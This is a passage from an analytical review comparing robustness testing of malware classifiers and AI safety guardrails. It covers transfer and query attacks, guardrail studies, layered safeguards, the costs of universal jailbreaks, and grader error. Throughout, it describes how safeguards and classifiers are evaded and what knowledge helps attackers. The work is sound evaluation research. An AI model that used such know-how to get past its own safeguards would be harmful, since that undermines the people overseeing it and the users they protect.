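where *s(a)* is the success rate of attack *a*. Both attackers have to face the same classifier at the same threshold, with the same limits on effort and on what they may change. An attacker who has the weights but may add only 3 KB to a file can easily do worse than one without the weights who may add 300 KB.

Testers try only a few of the attacks available to each attacker, so an attacker who knows less about the classifier can have a higher measured success rate. In *Adversarial EXEmples*, Demetrio and colleagues tried the same kind of file modification against MalConv with gradients and then with queries. The gradient version had little effect, while the query version got malware past the classifier. The team found that the gradient was mostly zero at the places the attack could change, so it gave almost no information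 about which changes would lower the score. The query version needed no gradient because it tried changes and observed the scores.

An attacker with MalConv's weights could have run the query version too, so the poor white-box result shows only that this gradient method failed.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treats this kind of reversal as a warning sign. When attackers without the weights beat attackers with them, the defence may be making its gradients useless without removing the weaknesses that attackers exploit. The paper examined nine defences presented as white-box robust at a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. New attacks got past six of them completely and the seventh partially. MalConv was not designed to hide its gradients, but its white-box result can mislead readers in the same way.

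Testers can prevent the reversal by including every query attack in the white-box test and counting an input as an evasion if any attack works on it. The white-box rate then can't be lower than the query rate on the same inputs. Without that step, a low white-box rate is weak evidence that query attacks will fail.

The choice of attacker can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. Demetrio and colleagues compared networks of the same design trained on EMBER and on a larger, proprietary collection. They found that the networks trained on the larger collection were less robust in nearly all the white-box tests but more robust to query-based attacks. A developer deciding whether to collect more data would draw opposite conclusions from the two kinds of test. The networks with more training data also had a much lower detection rate before the attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

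### From one classifier to another

In a transfer test, the attacker prepares inputs on one model without access to the target, so the result depends on both models. In *Adversarial EXEmples*, attacks prepared on the networks with more training data had little effect on those with less. Networks of similar design with the same training data gave similar transfer results, and Demetrio and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned the same blind spots.

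The decision-tree model resisted every transferred attack. The modified bytes affect only a few of its 2,381 measurements and were not chosen with those measurements in mind. The model also resisted most of the query attacks, but one, the padding attack from the study of payload size, got malware past it.

The same padding attack failed against the deeper networks because most of the added content fell outside the part of the file they take as input. The decision trees and the networks therefore each withstood attacks that worked on the other. The trees would have looked robust to everything in a study that left out the padding attack, and the networks would have looked better than the trees if padding had been the only attack tested.

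Outside researchers can also use transfer to test commercial products whose models they can't obtain. In their study of payload size, Demetrio and colleagues modified 200 malware samples to get past the decision trees, then submitted them to VirusTotal, which had 70 antivirus engines. On average, 46.6 engines detected the original files and 34.5 detected the modified ones. For comparison, the team also submitted the original files with 50 KB of random content added to each, and an average of 40.8 engines detected them.

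The team also reported detection rates for nine leading products without naming them. Five of them show how much the results varied.

| Product | Original malware detected | After changes prepared on the decision trees | After random additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 93.5% | 30.5% | 85.5% |
| AV9 | 67.0% | 16.5% | 54.5% |
| AV3 | 85.0% | 43.5% | 46.0% |
| AV2 | 85.0% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| AV5 | 83.5% | 73.0% | 79.0% |

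The paper's main result is that the attack evades more than 12 engines on average. But random additions evaded almost six, so nearly half of that effect may need no knowledge of any classifier. Random content caused almost all of the drop in AV3's detection. It had little effect on AV1, but the prepared changes lowered AV1's detection by a further 55 points, which suggests that AV1 shares some weakness with the decision trees. Demetrio and colleagues think some of the products use similar machine-learning detectors as a first check.

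However, the random baseline may be too weak. It was always 50 KB, while the same kind of attack on the decision trees added an average of at least 356 KB in the main experiments. The paper doesn't mention matching the two sizes, so some of the difference between the last two columns could come from the amount of content.

Demetrio and colleagues expected most commercial products to be unaffected, but the test showed that a weakness in a research model can extend to products on sale. They also expect an attack aimed directly at a product to do better. This fits the inequality above, because someone who can query a product can also send it the transferred files. But the added content never runs, so a product that watches how programs behave might still stop a file that its scanner missed.

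*STACK*, by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, reports that attacks on a pipeline of AI safeguard classifiers succeeded 71% of the time with query access to the pipeline and 33% of the time by transfer.

### What knowledge helped against an AI guardrail

In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) tested how much different kinds of knowledge help an attacker. They work at Uber, which uses the guardrail around AI agents that serve its customers. The guardrail uses an open-weight language model to compare each request and reply with written lists of what the agent should and shouldn't do. The agent's owner can configure it to block harmless off-topic requests as well as malicious ones.

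Six AI models acted as attackers and could try again over several turns if their first attempt failed. The researchers gave them three levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|
| 1 | The general architecture of the system |
| 2 | The exact model behind the guardrail and the structure of its prompt |
| 3 | The full text of the list of allowed requests |

The list helped attackers most. Attackers who already knew there was a guardrail gained no further advantage from knowing the exact model. The guardrail blocked over 85% of attacks from the most capable attacker with the list, and at least 90% in all other cases.

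The result concerns how much knowing the model's name helps an attacker who writes prompts. The attackers learned which model the guardrail used, but the study doesn't describe any of them downloading it to practise on or to calculate gradients. This doesn't show that access to a model's weights is useless.

The size of the list's advantage is also unclear, because Pal and colleagues give no separate figures for the three levels. "Over 85%" and "at least 90%" could be only a few points apart. The attacking models also refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first-turn attacks. A skilled person, or a model without the same safety training, might have done better with the same information.

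Pal and colleagues think a real attacker is unlikely to have the exact list. However, their threat model assumes that attackers know in general what the agent is for, which is what the list describes. An attacker might be able to reconstruct a useful part of the list from the product's help pages, although the experiment didn't test an approximate list.

The paper also shows how much the error rate can vary between tests of the same screening model:

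- On a benchmark with fixed attacks, it missed 3% of the adversarial messages.
- In an earlier comparison of candidate models, it allowed 15% of a set of generic adversarial requests to one production agent.
- In production, it wrongly allows fewer than 2% of the requests it should block.

These tests used different agents, lists and requests, so the figures don't contradict each other. But the production figure could easily mislead someone who wants to know how often attacks get through. Suppose that 95% of the requests a guardrail should block come from customers who have gone off topic, and the other 5% are deliberate attacks. If the guardrail misses 1% of the off-topic requests and 15% of the attacks, the service could truthfully report an overall miss rate of 1.7%.

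### From familiar prompts to new ones

A classifier can do worse on new inputs even when no attacker adapts to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Across the nine models Young compared, accuracy was 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

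These are accuracy figures, so they count both the harmful prompts a model caught and the harmless ones it correctly allowed. By Young's totals, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A model that allows nearly everything will therefore score much lower on the new set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both.

The totals allow separate estimates of detection rates. The last two columns below are ranges because the totals don't show how each model did on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

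| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Estimated detection, public prompts | Estimated detection, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so its drop comes almost entirely from the sets' different mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard did get worse at catching harmful prompts, from about nine in ten of the public ones to only about a third of the new ones. On these estimates, the stronger models got substantially worse on new attacks. Young concludes that all the models did, which is doubtful for some of the weaker ones.

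Qwen3Guard's drop may be due to some of the public prompts being in its training data, but Young says this can't be proved. The new prompts also differ in style. They place requests in plausible professional settings, while many of the public ones are openly harmful. A model could do badly on that style even if it had seen none of the public prompts in training.

Some of the errors may also be disagreements about policy. Young gives "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" as an example of the new prompts that guard models tend to miss, but many services would want a model to answer it. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but a guard model trained under another policy could correctly allow a prompt they had marked for refusal.

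Young presented every prompt once and didn't adapt any of them to a particular model. The results are therefore evidence about how well a guard model generalises. They can't show how much an attacker would gain from access to the model's weights or scores.

### From single safeguards to a whole system

Operators often combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on whether the safeguards miss the same attacks. If two safeguards let through shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the same prompts, the share that passes both is

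$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two safeguards that each miss 20% of attacks will together miss 4% if ρ is 0, 12% if it is 0.5 and 20% if it is 1. In the last case, the second safeguard adds nothing.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, argue that researchers have confused three different measurements of how safeguards fail together:

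| Measurement | What the tester does | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable requests | Attacks each safeguard separately and compares which harmful requests succeed | Whether the same requests can get past each safeguard in some form |
| Shared misses | Gives every safeguard the same prompts | The correlation ρ in the formula |
| Success against the whole system | Attacks all the safeguards together | What the operator actually faces |

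The same request might get past two safeguards in separate tests, but with different prompts, each of which the other safeguard would have caught. The separate tests would then make the pair look weaker than it is.

Alotaibi and Ahmed took all three measurements on seven safeguards, including a guard model, a filter for unlikely text, and two detectors that read the AI model's internal activity. The main tests used 100 harmful requests and Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model with weak safety training. An automated attack adapted its prompts to each safeguard, and the researchers ran it three times.

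#### Shared weaknesses

Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards in the first measurement ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These figures don't show that the safeguards share weaknesses, because when the researchers ran the same attack twice with no safeguards, the results had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair exceeded this by more than 0.03, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

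Vicuna answers some harmful requests more readily than others, and accounting for this removed 71% of the correlation. The safeguards tend to fail on the same requests, but the experiment doesn't show that this is due to anything they have in common. Malware researchers who compare which files evade two detectors could run into the same problem if some files are easier to disguise than others.

In the second measurement, two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 on 800 shared prompts, but only because neither blocked anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend also running the same prompts with no safeguards for comparison.

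That comparison can also show when a high block rate gives little protection. On a second AI model, Llama-2-7b-chat, one detector blocked 64% of the shared prompts, but the results were nearly the same as with no safeguards because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

#### The assembled system

For the third measurement, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the combined safeguards directly. They compared the result with a prediction from the separate tests, in which they counted a request as successful only if it had got past every safeguard when each was tested alone.

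| Test on Vicuna-7B | Predicted from separate tests | Measured on the whole system | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, six safeguards without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Attack success, all seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% | not applicable |

Without any safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The six safeguards together did better than the best one alone, but by less than half the margin predicted from the separate tests. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

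The prediction for harmless requests was wrong too. The full system refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some safeguards change how the AI model generates its answer, so they can affect each other in ways that separate tests don't detect. On Llama-2, no attack got past all seven safeguards in 300 attempts, but the system also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Llama-2 refused many of these by itself, and the safeguards blocked the rest.

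With all seven safeguards in place on Vicuna, the guard model accounted for nearly all of the drop in attack success. On its own, it cut the success rate from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second automated attack, which tested about 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with about 720 for the first. The second attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, so an operator who had seen only the first result would have underestimated its success rate by a factor of six.

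The guard model also contributed less in the second test than its failure rate alone suggests. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that about 81% of attempts failed with the guard model, but 78% failed with no safeguard. In the main experiment, attacks on a safeguard got extra search because they started from prompts produced by an earlier attack on the unprotected model. If the attack on the guard model in the second test had the same advantage, these figures understate how much the guard model helped.

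The study used small AI models from 2023, and every attack was a single message, so the percentages may be very different for a current commercial service. Operators still have good reason to test the whole system, because in this study separate tests of its parts made it look better than it was at handling both attacks and harmless requests.

### Which patterns recur

If testers try enough methods, direct attacks should do at least as well as transfer attacks in almost any field, because attackers with direct access can also use transferred inputs. Finding this result for both malware detectors and AI safety classifiers therefore doesn't show that they have similar weaknesses. A similar-sized gap between direct and transfer attacks would be more informative, but the malware results vary too much between models and products to give a typical gap.

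The patterns that logic doesn't guarantee are more useful, and the best supported is that a classifier's performance on one collection of inputs can be a poor guide to its performance on another. MalConv detected 92% of the malware in one collection and 69% in another, even though the second test used a more lenient threshold. Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell much further on Young's new prompts. Neither comparison involved an attacker who had adapted to the classifier.

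False alarm rates are just as hard to carry over. Digregorio and colleagues had to abandon the recommended threshold for a malware detector because it missed too much of their original malware. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one detector flagged 1.8% of the general instructions used to set its threshold but 26% of the harmless prompts in the benchmark. A higher rate was to be expected because the benchmark's harmless prompts resemble its harmful ones, but an operator who relied on the 1.8% figure would still have badly underestimated false alarms on such prompts.

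Some evidence in both fields suggests that testing parts of a system makes the whole look more robust than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this directly for AI safeguards. Ponte and colleagues called their malware robustness figures an upper bound for the same reason, but didn't measure how much lower the figures would be under a direct attack on the whole system.

Another possible pattern is that knowing a system's rules can help an attacker more than knowing its model, but the two results that suggest this are too different to support a general rule. Ponte and colleagues' attackers had a complete file classifier, and gained far more from the malware signatures than from the classifier alone. Pal and colleagues' attackers gained most from the list of allowed requests, but they had only a model's name to compare it with.

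There is too little evidence to say how much access to an AI safety classifier's weights helps an attacker. Measuring this would require attacking the same guard model with and without access to its weights, using the same requests, threshold and limits on effort. None of the AI studies described so far did this, and none compared attackers who saw a classifier's scores with attackers who saw only its decisions. An operator who has only a white-box figure for a guard model therefore can't use the malware results to estimate how often an attacker who sees only refusals would succeed.

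## What takes the place of payload size, and what counts as success

Testers can compare two attackers fairly only if both work under the same limits. Malware researchers often express part of those limits as payload size, but a prompt has no obvious equivalent, because an attacker can reword it completely. Tests of AI safety classifiers therefore need another way to limit the attacker, and another way to check that an input that gets past the classifier is still useful to the attacker.

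### What payload size does in a malware study

Payload size limits how much the attacker can change and roughly indicates how conspicuous the altered file is. A small payload doesn't guarantee that the file still works as malware, so researchers require that separately.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes four constraints on any attack that must produce a real object, such as a working program, and not just a list of numbers. The last column below extends these constraints to prompts.

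| Constraint | Question for the tester | Malware | Prompt sent to an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | What can the attacker change? | Often only additions, because removing code could break the program | Almost any wording |
| Preserved semantics | What has to stay the same? | The malicious behaviour | The help the attacker gets from the answer |
| Plausibility | Would the result look normal to a person? | It resembles a real, functioning program | It resembles ordinary use, if anyone looks |
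| Robustness to preprocessing | Would the change survive routine processing? | Tools may strip out unused code | The service may clean or convert the text first |

With images, a tight limit on how far each pixel may change can restrict the attacker, preserve the picture's content and hide the change from a viewer. With software, the same kind of limit can be misleading. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked two Android malware detectors, DREBIN and a hardened version called Sec-SVM, both of which later served as baselines in the Android competition. Sec-SVM was designed to make attackers change more features, and it did. But the attack still evaded both detectors with every app that the team's software could modify without an error, usually after less than 100 seconds of modification per app. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM also had general statistics similar to those of the apps that evaded DREBIN.

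Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness. One edit to an app can change many features at once, so the count may not reflect how much work the attacker did. Measures for prompts could have the same problem, since something easy to count may have little to do with how much work an attack takes.

### No agreed distance between prompts

Edit distance, the most obvious candidate for text, doesn't reliably track changes in meaning. It is the number of characters that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Turning "lock the door" into "unlock the door" takes only two letters but reverses the meaning. "Make sure nobody can get in" shares very little text with "lock the door" but means much the same thing.

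Researchers have tested text classifiers using edit distance and human judgments of whether the altered text still looked natural. These measures make sense when the text itself is harmful, as with an abusive comment, because readers still have to understand the insult. A prompt is only a means of getting an answer, so an attacker can change all of its wording.

Attacks on AI safety classifiers are also conspicuous in a different way from malware. Perhaps nobody will read an oddly worded prompt, but an operator who monitors accounts may notice an account that keeps triggering the classifier. The table compares how well five possible replacements for payload size would serve its two purposes in malware studies.

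| Measure | As a limit on the attacker | As a sign of conspicuousness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Easy to set, but allows any wording that fits | Weak, since ordinary users paste in long documents |
| Number of queries | Easy to set and enforce | Useful on a monitored service, irrelevant on a private copy |
| Computing cost | Possible to calculate for open models | None |
| Expert hours | Requires a log kept during the test | None |
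| Money | Depends on prices and on what the tester includes | None |

Prompt length most resembles payload size but is probably the least useful measure, because an AI model can write a long prompt in seconds. The number of queries is the only measure that does both jobs reasonably well, but testers have to define a query, because a limit of "one attempt" could mean a single message or a whole conversation. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a comparison of 15 models, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with a single message and 24.68% of the time over a conversation of several turns. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models, though three Amazon models did better against the longer attacks.

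### Computing cost

Queries can also differ enormously in the work behind them. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring an attack by its arithmetic operations instead. They estimate the computation for running a text through a model once as

$$C\approx 2NL$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *L* is the length of the text in tokens. They add up this cost for every model involved in the attack, including any that writes the prompts and the one that judges the answers. Prompt length therefore still counts, but only as one part of the price.

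The team tested ten small open-weight models with three existing attack methods and a limit of ten steps per harmful request. One method uses ready-made templates, another has an AI model revise the prompt, and the third uses the target's gradients. One step of the gradient method takes about as much computation as running its text through the target 131 times, so the ten-step limit allows it far more computation than the template method.

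For each method, Ehghaghi and colleagues plot how the share of successful requests rises with the average computation spent. They also report how much computation it takes to succeed on half the requests. The table gives some of their results on a set of 200 requests, with computation in trillions of operations.

| Target model | Templates: success in ten steps | Templates: computation to reach half | Gradients: success in ten steps | Gradients: computation to reach half |
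|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 21.2 | 36% | Never reached half |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 83% | 24.5 | 67% | 189.0 |

The template attack succeeds almost as often on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one. To reach half the requests, though, it takes nearly three times as much computation on the larger model as on the smaller, and the gradient attack takes 20 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues read this as greater resistance, but much of the increase may come from the model's size. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so by the formula each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation, even if it is no harder to fool.

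The last two rows are more interesting because the models are the same size. Extra safety training slightly increased the computation needed for the template attack and made the gradient attack much more successful. In the model with this extra training, the computation needed for the template attack also varied about fivefold between categories of harm. It was lowest for cybercrime and highest for harassment, so an average over all categories would have hidden how little computation the attack needed for cybercrime.

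The half-way mark doesn't distinguish between attacks that fail to reach it. Against one version of another model, Tulu 3, the gradient attack succeeded on 31% of requests and the revising attack on 42%. Neither reached half, so both are recorded as needing infinite computation, although the revising attack gained about seven times as much success per unit of computation. The full curve shows this difference, which a single summary figure can hide.

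It is also unclear how much these computing requirements would hinder attackers. A full run of the gradient attack on 200 requests took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor, or roughly one to three minutes per request. When both requirements are this small, a twentyfold difference may not deter an attacker. On a hosted service, the provider runs the target model and the attacker pays whatever the provider charges. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test hosted models or attacks that adapt to a particular defence, so their accounting method is more useful to other testers than their numbers are.

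### Expert hours

Computing cost doesn't include the work of the person who devises the attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of AISI's red team, Davies (2025) measures effort by how long the team took to find a universal jailbreak. It took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another released six months later. The team still broke every model it tested.

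The time also depends on the subject. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in safeguards for a narrow set of subjects. An operator who saw only the five-hour figure could badly overestimate the model's other safeguards.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The ten-minute result, for example, came from a public attack that the team already knew, so it doesn't include the time somebody else had spent inventing the attack. The team's skill probably also changed in the six months between the two models. Davies says attackers have become more sophisticated each time defenders have made progress. If so, the 40-fold difference may understate how much the safeguards improved.

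Hours are still the most natural unit for a safety case that models how long attackers persist, but they need to be reported with a description of who the attackers were and what they already had when they started.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

A monetary measure could in principle include both computation and labour. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, put a price on jailbreaks in July 2026, when it tested the safeguards of hosted models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. FAR.AI assembled 1,500 attack variants from publicly known and in-house components, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by one experienced red teamer. It tried them on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

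Running every variant on every goal would have taken too many resources, so the team filtered the variants in three stages. A variant had to succeed on at least four of eight goals in a domain, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least 54 (75%) of all 72. The team counted every variant that passed the last stage as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain, and gave no partial credit to the others.

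| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The dollar figures are the team's spending on access to the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they leave out the cost of expertise. That cost matters because an attacker with the expert's experience would need far fewer attempts than one without it. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%.

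FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates what the $58 buys. It describes an attack that extracts harmful information "across every domain we tested", but the technical report counts a jailbreak if it is universal in at least one domain. The team found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The price also depends on how the imagined attacker spends money. Timm and colleagues calculated alternatives for an attacker who wants one universal jailbreak and stops after finding it. These also allow for variants that are near-copies of each other. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, FAR.AI's figures are:

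| Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|
| Average spending per jailbreak found | $24 |
| The attacker tries each variant on eight requests and tests only the promising ones on about 100 | $206 |
| The attacker runs the full test on every variant | $954 |

The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest for the same model, domain and set of variants. The ranking of the models is more dependable. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini 3.1 Pro was always the second cheapest.

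### When a test finds nothing

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI gives a lower bound of about $14,200. The reasoning starts from the chance of seeing no successes. If a share *r* of all possible variants are universal jailbreaks, then *n* random variants will all fail with probability

$$(1-r)^n$$

This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such variants work. FAR.AI converts this kind of limit into the cost of the search.

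The bound is the same for every model and domain in which the team found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also depends on the size of the test, and twice as many failures would roughly double it. It applies only to an attacker who searches in the same way. Timm and colleagues left out all attacks that adapt to the target's responses because these cost more to run, but they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave also says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

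FAR.AI's results cover models that were current in July 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes newer ones but uses a different measure, the chance that an attacker breaks the safeguards in one attempt. For chemical misuse, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 71 attempts against Astra and 18 against Neon. Readers can't convert these numbers into FAR.AI's dollar figures without knowing the price of an attempt, and breaking the safeguards once is much easier than finding a method that works on three quarters of requests.

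### Whether the answer is useful

All of these measures describe how much effort a successful attack takes, so they depend on what the tester counts as success. For malware, Pierazzi and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on a limited set of tests. They can at least run a program on an isolated machine and watch what it does.

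For an AI model, the counterpart of working malware is an answer that would help the attacker. Testers can't safely carry out instructions for a weapon to see whether they work, so they judge the text. Timm and colleagues used an AI model to score each answer on compliance with the request, relevance to the goal, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. To count as a success, an answer had to reach 0.75 on the first two scores and 0.5 on the checklist.

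This is stricter than checking whether the model refused, but it doesn't establish that the answer is correct. The team built the checklists from another AI model's answers, so a wrong answer could score well if it resembled them. Timm and colleagues say they didn't directly assess accuracy or how much an answer would help someone. They cite earlier evidence that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, and newer evidence that this effect disappears as models become more capable.

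Ehghaghi and colleagues use a yes-or-no verdict, which gives a barely useful answer the same weight as a detailed one. They suggest that later work should weigh successes by the harm and by the benefit to the attacker. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade a jailbreak separately on the capability it gives the attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use. Separate grades would distinguish a jailbreak that is easy to use but gives useless answers from one that is hard to use but gives dangerous answers.

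### Errors in judging success

To check the automatic grader, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand, none of them acting as a subject specialist. After a review of disagreements, the grader's labels matched theirs on 89% of the answers. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. It missed 33% of those in biology and 11% of those in cyber.

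The review probably makes the grader look slightly more accurate than it is. Before the review, the error rates were 2.9% and 28.5%. The team re-examined only the 84 answers on which the grader and the original labels disagreed, and changed 18 labels to match the grader. It did not re-examine the other 516 answers, which might have included cases where both were wrong.

Misses matter more than usual here because a variant has to clear a threshold. If the grader made the same errors on every variant, one that truly succeeded on a share *p* of requests would have an expected measured success rate of

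$$0.764\,p+0.023\,(1-p)$$

A variant that truly worked on 75% of requests would then score about 58% and fail. To score 75%, it would have to work on about 98% of requests. In biology, the grader missed a third of successes and made no false alarms in the sample, so even a variant that worked on every request would be expected to score only 67%.

That can't be quite right, because the expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. The grader must miss fewer successes with some variants than with others, perhaps because some variants draw more explicit answers. Also, for the two weaker models, the labelled sample had roughly equal numbers of answers that the grader had passed and failed, and the full test probably didn't. Still, the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of strong safeguards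 than the $14,200 bound suggests.

Grader misses are a less likely explanation for the empty results from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The hand-labelled sample included 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after review the team found no successful jailbreaks among them. Nobody labelled answers from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the grader's miss rate for those two models is unknown.

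## What safeguard evaluations disclose and what an honest figure states

Most people who depend on an AI safety classifier see only its test results, in a benchmark or in a system card (the report a company publishes with a new model). The field has no agreed rules for reporting these results, so how much people can learn from them about a particular attacker depends on what the testers chose to report.

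Reporting is further along in a neighbouring field, where developers measure how much their models could help someone with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write STREAM, a standard for reporting those measurements. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each had useful details the others lacked. But STREAM covers tests of what a model can do, and a report on a safeguard test also has to describe the person trying to get past the safeguards.

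### What four frameworks ask for

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), from a research organisation that studies AI governance, has seven recommendations. Developers should:

1. report how their safeguards do on shared benchmarks, for each type of biological risk, with the false positive rate on harmless prompts
2. report how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do
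3. report separately on each major way of offering the model
4. specify how safeguards will get stricter as models become more useful to attackers
5. explain how they reassess safeguards after new findings
6. give vetted researchers special access
7. add oversight wherever they relax restrictions for those researchers

The third recommendation matters most for attacker knowledge, because the same model can be released with very different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A robustness figure for "the model" would be ambiguous because it could refer to either product.

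MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a draft benchmark that gives each system a single headline number. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define it as

$$\text{Resilience Gap}=s_0-s_1$$

where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the share of safe responses to ordinary hazardous prompts and *s*<sub>1</sub> is the share after testers apply jailbreaks that are already public. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average gap of 19.81 percentage points across 39 text models. The draft covers only models with published weights and doesn't name them, so buyers can't use it to choose a product.

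Like the drop in detection in malware studies, the gap does not show how safe a system is under attack. A system that falls from 95% safe to 75% under attack has a gap of 20 points, and one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of five, but the first is still much safer. A system that refuses everything has a gap of zero. Readers therefore need the safe rates with and without an attack, as well as a false positive rate.

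Goel and colleagues use the same automated evaluator for both rates, which removes some of its errors but not all. Suppose it wrongly marks a share *u* of safe responses as unsafe and a share *v* of unsafe responses as safe. The measured gap is then

$$(1-u-v)(s_0-s_1)$$

With *u* at 10% and *v* at 5%, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 17. This assumes the evaluator errs at the same rates in both tests. If jailbroken responses are harder to judge, the measured gap could be off by more, in either direction.

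In their survey of jailbreak defences, Wang and colleagues propose measuring security, efficiency and utility together. They measure the attack success rate, the pass guardrail rate, the false positive rate, the delay the defence adds and the extra graphics memory it needs.

Wang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as finding the most effective of all possible prompts, but their attack success rate reflects only the attacks the testers ran. They use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe how much access the *defence* needs to the AI model, so a reader could easily mistake a black-box defence for one tested against black-box attackers.

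The fourth framework grades jailbreaks after someone has found them. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on these axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
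- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of it

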